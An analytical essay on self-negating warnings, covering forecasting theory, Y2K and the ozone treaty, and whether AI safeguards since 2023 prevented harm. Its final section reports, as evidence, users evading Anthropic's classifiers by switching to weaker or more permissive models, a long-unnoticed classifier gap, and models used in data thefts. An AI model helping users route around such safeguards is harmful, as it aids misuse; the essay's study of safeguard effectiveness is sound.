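If people act effectively on a warning, a later period without harm is weaker evidence against the warning, but it is never evidence for it. People who saw no danger were already nearly certain that no harm would occur, and people who believed the warning could be at most equally certain, even if they expected the action to work. If the action was certain to prevent all harm, an undecided person should remain exactly as undecided as before.

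The same is true if the rival view is that the danger was small, provided action was equally likely and equally effective on both views. However, if officials act only when they have private evidence of serious danger, the fact that they acted supports the warning. Once an observer knows they acted, the quiet period adds no further support for it.

People arguing about a past warning usually know whether anyone heeded it, so they no longer have to guess a. AI companies did not pause in 2023, so a was zero for a pause, and a pause cannot explain the absence of a catastrophe since then. Any other safeguard needs its own estimates of a and e.

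### When no published forecast can come true

Self-negating warnings can also leave an agency with no accurate risk figure to publish. Suppose a government will act against a disaster only if its scientific agency puts the risk at 30% or more. The disaster has a 50% chance if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts. If the agency publishes 50%, the government acts and the true chance becomes 5%. If the agency then corrects its figure to 5%, the government does nothing and the true chance is 50% again. Any figure of 30% or more makes the true chance 5%, and any lower figure makes it 50%, so no figure the agency publishes can be accurate.

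The most accurate forecast the agency can publish is just under 30%, which would be about 20 percentage points too low. A forecast of 30% would be 25 points too high. An agency that cared only about the size of its error would therefore publish the lower figure and leave the country unprotected.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that effects of this kind made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain how two papers answered him in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. Both papers showed that a public forecast can change people's behaviour and still come true. If R(p) is the result of publishing the forecast p, the forecaster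 needs a fixed point, a number for which

p = R(p)

Such a number must exist if p and R(p) stay within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the result from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch that diagonal somewhere. The agency's line misses the diagonal because it stays at 50% until the forecast reaches 30%, then drops suddenly to 5%.

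If the government responded gradually, the agency could find an accurate number. Suppose the chance that the government acts is equal to the published risk. Then

R(p) = 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.05 × p = 0.5 − 0.45p

and R(p) equals p when p is about 0.345. If the agency publishes 34.5%, the chance of disaster will indeed be 34.5%.

The agency would protect people best, however, by publishing a false forecast instead of this accurate one. If the agency announced that disaster was certain, the government would be sure to act and the chance of disaster would fall to 5%. Dupuy sees this predicament in Jonas's prophet, who must be a false prophet to be effective. The false forecast would probably not work for long, because a government that found the agency wrong year after year would stop responding in the same way.

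Scholars dispute how often the 1954 result applies. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics, such as Richard Henshel, who think that social life hardly ever meets the continuity condition. Laws seem to support them, since a parliament either passes a bill or doesn't. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) also observes that decision makers usually switch actions at some threshold. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

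Even if an accurate number exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would have to know everything that shapes people's response, including how much they will believe the forecast. Nobody knew that about the AI warnings of 2023. Several signatories of the pause letter expected little response to it.

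Computer scientists now study the same problem under the name of performative prediction, meaning predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, *Performative Prediction*, 2020). For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Engineers usually respond to such changes by retraining the model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's response to the model is mild enough and the way of measuring errors meets certain technical conditions. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle.

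The agency's forecasts behave similarly. Suppose that each year it publishes the previous year's true risk, starting with 50%. If the government acts only when the forecast is 30% or higher, the forecasts will alternate between 50% and 5% forever. If the government responds gradually, they will run 50%, 27.5%, 37.6%, 33.1% and so on, approaching 34.5%.

The agency could also make its long-run record look perfect while protecting people poorly. It could publish a figure just under 30% in five years out of nine, chosen at random, and exactly 30% in the other four. Disaster would then strike in 30% of years on average, as the forecasts implied, but a government that always acted would face only a 5% chance each year. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts can match outcomes in this way and still be poor.

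### Two forecasts instead of one

The agency can avoid the problem by publishing two probabilities of disaster, 50% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts. These are conditional forecasts, meaning that each applies to a given course of action, and both remain correct whatever the government decides. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) uses the same idea in its mathematics, giving each possible decision its own probability of the outcome.

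Dupuy explains that people who announce a catastrophe in order to avert it are describing what would happen without preventive measures. Ordinary warnings often work this way. His example is radio traffic reports, which name congested roads so that drivers will avoid them. If drivers do and the traffic flows, the report was not wrong.

The government can also use the two forecasts to apply the cost-loss rule, because the difference between them, here 45 percentage points, is how much action would reduce the risk. Waiting for the risk to reach 30% is a poor policy because it ignores that reduction.

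Two numbers may not be enough if the announcement has other effects. Suppose families move away from a river when they hear the forecast, whether or not the government builds a flood wall. The likely number of deaths without a wall then depends on whether the agency publishes its forecast, and the agency has to allow for that. A harder problem is that only one of the two conditions occurs. If the government builds the wall, a quiet year neither refutes nor confirms the 50% forecast.

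### How to show that a warning prevented the harm

Suppose an engineer says a dam will probably burst in the next big storm. The town council strengthens it, and the dam survives the winter. Anyone who claims that a warning like this was self-negating has to show that people acted because of it, that what they did worked, and that the harm would otherwise have been likely.

The council's records may show whether the warning led to the work. If the council had already ordered the work a year before the warning, the engineer may have been right about the danger but prevented nothing. Inspectors could check whether the work was effective by measuring how much of the water's force the new supports carried in a storm. Cracks in the original concrete, or the failure of unstrengthened dams of the same design in the same weather, might be evidence that the old dam would have burst. If no big storm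 came that winter, the dam would have survived without the work, so the warning didn't save the town, though the engineer's advice could still have been excellent.

The last part of the test, that the harm was otherwise likely, matters more than it may seem. Suppose 1,000 towns all heed a warning and take a measure that removes 80% of the risk.

| Chance of harm without the measure | Towns that escape harm | Towns that escape because of the measure | Share of escapes due to the measure |
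|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 990 | 40 | 4% |
| 40% | 920 | 320 | 35% |
| 90% | 820 | 720 | 88% |

Even when the risk is 40% and the measure is very effective, about two-thirds of the towns that escape harm would have escaped anyway. Someone who thought a 40% risk and no risk were equally likely should conclude, after a town gets through the winter unharmed, that there is only a one in six chance the measure saved it. The measure may still have been well worth taking, because if the risk was real, it prevented harm in 320 of the 1,000 towns.

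Without such evidence, the claim is open to abuse. After any quiet year, people who issued warnings can say the warnings worked, and officials can defend an expensive rule the same way. If they would also have taken a disaster as proof that they were right, no outcome could count against them. Dupuy complains that critics do the opposite, faulting prophets of doom whatever happens.

A wrong prediction is not enough to show that a warning worked either. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) studied models that doctors use to decide whom to treat. They proved that if such a model gives correct probabilities both before and after doctors start using it, its use has changed nothing. A model that helps doctors prevent heart attacks should start to overestimate how many of its high-risk patients will have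 one. But a model that was always too pessimistic also overestimates this number, so showing that a model helped requires finding out what would have happened to the patients without treatment.

### Warnings that bring the harm nearer

A warning can also make the predicted harm more likely. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), Merton described a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and no bank can pay everyone at once. In the model, e is negative in this case because people's response adds to the risk.

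When a warning can cause the harm it predicts, the harm is weak evidence that the warning was right. Suppose a bank is equally likely to be weak, with a 40% chance of failing on its own, or sound, with a 2% chance. If it fails without a rumour, the probability that it was weak rises from 50% to 95%. Now suppose a rumour causes a run that has a 90% chance of breaking any bank that would otherwise have survived. A weak bank then has a 94% chance of failing and a sound one about 90%, so after a failure the probability that the bank was weak is only 51%. The person who started the rumour may seem to have been proved right, but the failure is almost no evidence that the bank was weak before the run.

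van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical medical example. A hospital uses a model to predict which cancer patients will live longest and reserves radiotherapy for them. The patients with fast-growing tumours go without because the model predicts that they will die soon. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the very people it would have helped. They die sooner, and the model looks as accurate as ever.

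Despair can have a similar effect. Dupuy criticises the French politician Yves Cochet, who wrote in 2019 that the collapse of globalised society was certain by about 2030 and that people could do little to change its course. Readers who believe this have no reason to try. Dupuy cites the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who thought that people help to bring about war when they are certain it will come, but also drift into it through carelessness when they are certain of peace. Dupuy argues that fear should leave room for hope. Others have attributed to him the view that being certain of a catastrophe gives the best chance of avoiding it, which he rejects as absurd.

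Whether a warning prevents harm or causes it depends partly on how people respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route are hermits, so a forecast of heavy traffic tends to defeat itself, while depositors in a bank run are trackers, so a forecast of failure tends to fulfil itself. AI companies could be either. A company that expects its rivals to slow down might slow down too, or might see a chance to get ahead. If companies speed up when they expect their rivals to, warnings about how powerful AI will become could make the race faster. Marcus makes a similar complaint, that talk of imminent AGI made governments too eager for the technology. Critics who blame the warnings for a race have to show that companies or governments moved faster because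 of them, and not just for profit or military advantage.

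## How did investigators tell prevention from false alarm in Y2K and ozone depletion?

In the late twentieth century, people spent heavily to avert two predicted disasters: widespread computer failures in 2000 (Y2K) and the loss of the ozone layer. Neither disaster happened. Scientists can describe in some detail what the ozone treaty prevented, but people still argue about whether the Y2K repairs prevented much.

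In *The last word on Y2K* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur compared Y2K to a rumour in a German town that the year 1000 would bring rats to its public buildings. The town hired rat preventers at great expense, no rats appeared, and the town's leaders complained that they had paid for nothing. The rumour had some basis, because people had seen a few rats in the town hall basement. The leaders could have learned more about whether the preventers had worked by visiting a town that had hired none.

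### Two missing digits

To save memory, which was expensive in the 1960s, programmers stored years as two digits. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, gives the example of a program that calculates the age of someone born in 1950. In 1999 it subtracts 50 from 99 and gets 49, but in 2000 it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50. Some programs would carry on, some would corrupt their records by storing the wrong number, and some would stop. It was almost impossible to predict which a particular system would do.

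*Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that programmers expected owners to replace their computers long before two-digit years caused trouble. But official American standards of 1968 and 1971 allowed two-digit years, and programmers kept using them after memory was no longer expensive. The computer scientist Robert Bemer wrote in 1971 that such dates called for "extreme caution", and in 1979 that programs might fail in 2000 because of them. His warnings attracted little attention until the 1990s.

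Official forecasts of the consequences were much vaguer. In June 1998, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, admitted that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. In March 1999 the committee dismissed talk of the death of civilisation but called the problem "very real", according to Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions*.

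*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives several estimates of the cost of Y2K. The US Commerce Department estimated that American governments and businesses had spent about $100 billion, while the consultancy Gartner put the figure at $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion.

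The committee knew of hundreds of failures after 1 January 2000, nearly all of them minor and brief. Medicare, the American health insurance programme, was a day late in paying out $50 million. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down because they read the year as 1900. More seriously, a satellite-based military intelligence system failed at its ground station. The committee could not confirm every case, and thought most failures would never become public because companies had no reason to report them. Australia, Germany and 30 other countries reported no incidents to the international centre that coordinated Y2K work, although reliable news services had found incidents there.

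### Countries that did little

The Australian economist John Quiggin publicly predicted in 1999 that the Y2K bug might never cause trouble. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, because places that had done little also had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Most campaigners considered those repairs inadequate, and a British taskforce advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Yet computers in Europe kept working, as they did in the many schools and small firms that had not prepared.

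Quiggin also thought the evidence was available beforehand. Writing as John Q (2009) in *An echo of Y2K*, he pointed out that accounting software often works in financial years, and that many organisations began their financial year 2000 in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs. Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

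This is good evidence against a mass breakdown, but weaker evidence against a few serious failures. If the true risk implied an average of two critical failures in 1999 and about four in 2000, there was still about a 14% chance of seeing none in 1999. Accounting software also reveals little about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment, because these do not follow financial years. Gartner expected their failures to peak at the new year itself. Quiggin argued separately that changing a battery would reset a chip's clock, so a device that depended on the right date would already have failed.

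Quiggin would have preferred "fix on failure", waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it, for all but a few critical systems that must run without interruption. Before the new year, the American government's Y2K council found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The council took this to show that most such faults could be repaired without inconveniencing anyone, which is close to Quiggin's view.

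Defenders of the repairs have several explanations for Italy's good fortune:

- **Shared repairs.** Latecomers could use diagnostic software and experience that American organisations had already paid for, and multinational companies repaired their own foreign offices. Quiggin replied that this hardly fits the official story, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and asked why Australia had not copied Italy.
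- **Late repairs.** The Senate committee thought that observers had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Much of it consisted of setting computers' clocks back, a cheap but temporary repair.
- **Less dependence on computers.** Quiggin accepted this for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy. If old software was the danger, he added, countries with older computers should have had more trouble.
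- **Staff on standby.** Some organisations switched to manual operation or had extra workers ready, so they could deal with faults before anyone else noticed.
- **Silence.** Bennett told the Senate that many people overseas were embarrassed about their Y2K problems and did not talk about them, as Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports.

The first two explanations weaken the comparison, because Italy did make repairs. They also support part of Quiggin's case. If a country could protect itself in a few months with borrowed tools and altered clocks, others could probably have spent less, though somebody had to develop the tools first. Wrong invoices could have gone unreported, but a long national power cut could not.

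### The fault, the collapse and the money

The Y2K fault was real. Some unrepaired programs misread dates in 2000, and engineers had found others with the same fault in testing. Quiggin's blog post *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, drew comments from several of these engineers. One had worked on software for medical laboratories and recalled finding faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. Laboratory samples perish and some tests are urgent, so fixing the software only after it failed could have hurt patients. Quiggin agreed that the repairs had succeeded in large organisations with critical systems.

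The forecast of severe disruption in unprepared countries was wrong. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, made a stronger claim that is harder to test. He said soon after the new year that the world as people knew it would have ended if they had done nothing more from early 1998 onwards. That condition never held, because banks and governments did repair their most important systems. Italy's experience makes his claim doubtful, but it cannot show what would have happened if nobody anywhere had made repairs.

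Even if the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster, the last billion dollars spent may have achieved nothing. If, for example, repairing critical systems had cost $30 billion of the American total and prevented nearly all the harm, the other $70 billion would need a separate justification. Nobody has worked out the real figures. Quiggin complained that Australia's 17-page report on an estimated A$12 billion of spending did not attempt to compare costs and benefits. Some of the spending was not wasted even if the danger was small, because it paid for new equipment that organisations would have had to buy eventually.

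The Senate committee defended the spending based on what it had learned in 1998 and early 1999. At that time, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. It may therefore have been reasonable to start a large programme in 1998 but unreasonable to continue all of it in late 1999. Quiggin thought the evidence was decisive by mid-1999.

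Few people had a reason to say that Y2K spending was excessive. Managers risked blame and lawsuits if they recommended waiting and something broke, but if they overspent, they could attribute the quiet new year to the repairs. Quiggin observed that nobody sued over the waste afterwards.

### A world without the ozone treaty

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. CFCs break down in the stratosphere and release chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone without being used up. Laboratory experiments and atmospheric measurements confirmed this, and a hole in the ozone layer began to appear over Antarctica each spring. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal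 Protocol to limit the chemicals, and later amendments ended most production.

The harm had therefore begun, and the remaining question was how much worse it would have become without regulation. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world that never regulated the chemicals. They assumed that nobody noticed the danger in 1974 and that production then grew by 3% a year. Their model calculated how chemistry, sunlight, temperature and winds would affect one another up to 2065.

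In this simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2020 the Arctic has an ozone hole of its own. In the tropics, ozone at a height of about 20 km stays fairly steady until the early 2050s, then falls almost to zero within six years as the air becomes cold enough for the reactions that now occur over Antarctica. By 2065, midday summer sun in the northern middle latitudes would visibly burn fair skin in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

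Two tests give good reason to trust the model. When Newman and colleagues ran it with the real history of emissions, it reproduced past ozone levels reasonably well, and the chlorine in its upper stratosphere declined by 0.8% a year, the rate satellites had measured. A second, simpler model gave very similar losses after 2000 and the same collapse in the tropics. Both tests required a known mechanism and decades of measurements.

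The assumption about growth is less certain because it concerns what companies would have done. CFC production had been growing by 12% to 17% a year before 1974, so the simulation's 3% looks cautious, but over 91 years it still multiplies production almost 15 times. At 1.5% a year, production would only have reached the simulation's 2020 level in 2065. Newman and colleagues admit that nobody can predict how much the world would have produced. They found that ozone falls roughly in proportion to the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, so anyone who expects slower growth can estimate the ozone loss from a lower level of these chemicals. Slower growth would only delay the destruction, as long as production kept growing.

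The figure for 2065 is also less certain than the one for 2020. By 2050 the simulated stratosphere holds about seven times the real stratosphere's peak level of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine, far beyond anything scientists have observed. The model also leaves out some effects, such as how stronger ultraviolet light would change the chemistry of the lower atmosphere.

Permanent inaction was also not the most likely alternative to the 1987 treaty. If governments had refused to sign, they might well have changed their minds in the 1990s or 2000s as the damage grew. In that case, the treaty prevented only the additional loss that the delay would have caused. The study shows how dangerous the chemicals were, but crediting the treaty with preventing the whole 67% loss requires assuming that no government or company would have acted later.

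### One bad year for the ozone hole

Since 1987 scientists have been able to check the treaty's effect without waiting for the ozone layer to heal, by measuring chlorine in the atmosphere. The chlorine level (adjusted to include bromine) peaked in 1993, according to *The World Already Avoided* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015). Air takes about four to six years to reach the upper stratosphere, so the level there should peak a few years later. Over Antarctica it peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The ozone itself will take much longer to recover, and the WMO expects it to return to its 1980 level over Antarctica around 2066 if current policies continue.

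The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty worked. The 2025 hole was small and closed early. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, although NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) adds that it was not as deep as other large ones. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), a press release from a Colorado research institute, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. With more chlorine in the air, the hole would have been even larger. Chlorine levels hardly changed between the two years, but someone judging the treaty by a single year's hole would call it a success in 2025 and might call it a failure in 2026.

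This method works only while measurements continue. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### What each method needs

Investigators used four methods in these two cases, and each depends on evidence that may not exist for another warning.

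| Method | What it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compare places that acted with places that did not | Places with similar exposure to the danger, honest reports of failures, and no help passing between them | Italy benefited from other countries' Y2K repairs, and the whole world shares one ozone layer |
| Model the unregulated world | A tested mechanism, past data to check the model against, and a defensible guess at what people would have done | Nobody had a tested model of how one computer failure would lead to others |
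| Inspect faults that people found and fixed | Records of the faults, and a test of what each would have done if left alone | Engineers remember the serious faults, and nobody combined their records |
| Track an indicator that moves before the harm | A proven link to the harm, and measurements that began before the policy took effect | A smooth 1999 for accounting software revealed little about embedded chips |

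The third method could have settled much of the argument about Y2K. Suppose a hospital had found 1,000 date faults. Its engineers could have copied the old software onto spare machines, set the clocks forward to 2000 and tested 50 randomly chosen faults. If 48 only printed a wrong date and two stopped the system, the best estimate would be that the repairs had prevented 40 serious failures. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 140, but even that range would be far more useful than knowing only that engineers had fixed 1,000 faults. The hospital could then have compared the cost of the repairs with the cost of fixing those failures as they occurred.

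The methods can also make up for one another's weaknesses. There is no second Earth that kept using CFCs to compare with ours, but falling chlorine levels show that the treaty had its intended effect on the atmosphere, and the model shows why that effect mattered. For Y2K, the comparison between countries is strong evidence that there would have been no general collapse without the repairs, but only an inspection of the faults could show how many local failures the repairs prevented.

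### Does Y2K resemble AI?

In a May 2026 essay comparing Y2K with AI, the historian Zachary Loeb admits that we cannot learn from Y2K whether AI will end the world, and thinks that arguments about doomsday may distract people from duller dangers. Two-digit dates began as a sensible way to save money, became a standard, and caused trouble decades later. By then computers ran power, telephones, banking and health care, so even people who never touched one depended on the programmers' early choices. Loeb sees companies building AI into banking, telecommunications and the oil and gas industry, also to cut costs and work more efficiently, and expects that people who refuse to use AI may come to depend on it anyway.

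Loeb considers Y2K a real problem that people solved in time, but does not discuss the countries that did little about it. Their experience suggests that even when people depend heavily on computers, not every fault is dangerous. When a billing program failed in 2000, staff usually corrected the bills by hand. They could do the same for an AI system only if someone still knew how to do its work.

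The comparison has a more basic weakness as a way to judge warnings of an AI catastrophe. Y2K had a known fault, date and repair. An engineer could set a computer's clock forward, watch the program fail, correct it and run the test again. Everyone had the same deadline, and within weeks of it people could see that the worst forecasts had been wrong. People who fear that AI will escape human control cannot point to one line of code that would cause it, a day on which it will happen, or a repair that engineers know will work. The quiet start to 2000 and the successful repairs therefore give no reason to expect that AI will turn out harmless or that engineers will fix it in time.

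Loeb's narrower point holds despite this objection. A company can already list the services that would stop if an AI system failed, and practise running them without it, even if nobody knows what the fault will be or when it will appear.

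## Have AI safeguards adopted since 2023 prevented the harms warned of?

Governments and companies have adopted several AI safeguards since 2023, and some have stopped people from misusing AI. There is much less evidence that they have prevented a catastrophe, because for most of the period models were probably too weak to cause one even without safeguards. To credit the warnings of 2023 with preventing a catastrophe, one would have to show that people adopted safeguards because of the warnings, that the safeguards worked, and that a catastrophe was likely without them.

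### What was adopted, and when

The strongest measures proposed in 2023 were a pause and, for the riskiest models, licences. The leading companies did not pause, and neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence to train or release a frontier model.

AI companies wrote safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But a company can rewrite its own framework. In October 2026, the campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's latest version had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control, regardless of what its rivals did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended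 the change as necessary for flexibility.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and some use classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. GPT-4 already refused many requests when OpenAI released it in March 2023, so the warnings of that spring cannot have caused developers to start training models to refuse.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* explains that these developers must disclose how they apply national and international standards,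 and publish a report on each new model's abilities, limits and risks before releasing it. They must report a safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts the public in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, it does not forbid a company to release a model that fails the company's own tests.

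| Measure | In force since | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | Before the 2023 warnings | Users find ways around it |
| Company safety frameworks | September 2023 for Anthropic, later for others | Companies can rewrite them |
| Anthropic's stricter safeguards against biological misuse | May 2025 | They cover only some topics and some models |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply |
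| SB 53 | January 2026 | It requires disclosure and sets no safety standard |
| A pause | Never | |
| Licences in the US or EU | Never | |

A measure can prevent harm only after it takes effect, or shortly before if companies prepare for it. SB 53 has been in force for 11 of the roughly 44 months since the pause letter, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for only four months. Neither can explain why 2023 and 2024 passed without a catastrophe.

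Stanford Law School doubts that disclosure will do much even now, because financial disclosure rules did not prevent the 2008 crash. This argument is weak because any crises that disclosure did prevent never happened, so they cannot be counted. A more convincing complaint is that SB 53 lets companies describe their precautions without proving that they work.

The American government has moved towards testing models before release. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the leading companies accepted a voluntary framework that lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration has not published the framework, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't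 happy*, reports that it appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that refuses to take part breaks no law, so the framework is not the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, although one critic called it a "de facto licensing regime". The framework also came too late to explain most of the quiet period.

It is also unclear how far the 2023 warnings led to these measures. Amodei attributes Anthropic's biological safeguards to worrying results in the company's own trials and to misuse attempts it had blocked. The company might have run those trials without any open letter.

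### How much do models help a novice with biology?

Anderljung and colleagues feared that a model would let a non-expert make a biological weapon. Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much models help beginners, but neither counted attempts to make a weapon or measured the harm that safeguards prevented.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Without being taught how, the participants attempted tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had in summer 2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks,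 compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The people with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but that analysis was also compatible with no benefit.

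The classifiers were off during the trial. If beginners with unprotected models hardly ever finished, classifiers were probably not what kept beginners from making viruses in 2025. The trial provides weaker evidence about trained biologists or people who have more than eight weeks, and no evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Models helped beginners far more with tasks done on a computer. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little biology experience worked on hard problems for up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models alone often scored higher still, so the beginners were not getting all the help available.

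Although these models had their ordinary safeguards on, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and dangerous uses. This is fairly direct evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 let a great deal of such information through. They may still have blocked requests for help with a weapon, which are more alarming than questions from a biology test. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had just introduced its stricter protections.

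The two results are consistent if the main obstacle for beginners in 2025 was practical skill. A model could explain a procedure, but the user still had to keep cells alive and order the right materials, and models often recommended the wrong ones. In that case, safeguards that restrict information would have had little harm to prevent, but they could matter a great deal once models get better at guiding people through laboratory work.

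Anthropic thinks this may already be happening with trained scientists. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that tests clearly showed its 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company can no longer say this about its current models, and restricts a wide range of biological questions on the strongest ones. If its judgement is right, biological safeguards may now be preventing harm, but they have had little time to do so.

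The safeguards have also had gaps. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own risk assessment, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. No known attack followed, which suggests that preventing a disaster did not depend on the missing protection alone. This is weak evidence, however, because people who wanted to misuse the models may not have known about the gap either.

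### Misuse that developers stopped

Developers can see what people try to do with their models, and Anthropic's report describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes five biological cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave covert access to Anthropic's models to scientists in countries where the company does not operate. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. The research continued, and Claude eventually helped edit some of its results.

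The safeguards did better against a researcher who planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest for several weeks. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, much less than a stronger model would have given. This is the best evidence in the report that a safeguard reduced the help a user received. It does not show that the safeguard prevented an outbreak, because the researcher may not have intended one and might not have caused one even with a stronger model.

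In the other three cases the classifiers hardly interfered. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on viruses of the smallpox family in about an hour. The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep beginners from making known weapons, and it concludes that the classifiers cannot detect an expert's intent. It now favours restricting the most advanced biological abilities to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

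It would be a mistake to count each blocked request as a harm prevented, because a request is only an attempt. Suppose a company blocks 100 people who want help with a dangerous project. If 60 of them get equally good help elsewhere, and two of the other 40 would have succeeded with the company's model but not without it, the safeguard has prevented two dangerous projects. It may still be well worth having, but the company's records contain only the number of people blocked.

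In cybercrime, many of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage operation that used Claude to help steal more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals it links to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Anthropic eventually blocked both groups' accounts, which may have prevented further thefts but came too late for these victims. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That total includes only cases with enough detail to study, so it is a minimum for how often people tried, and it does not show how many attacks the bans prevented.

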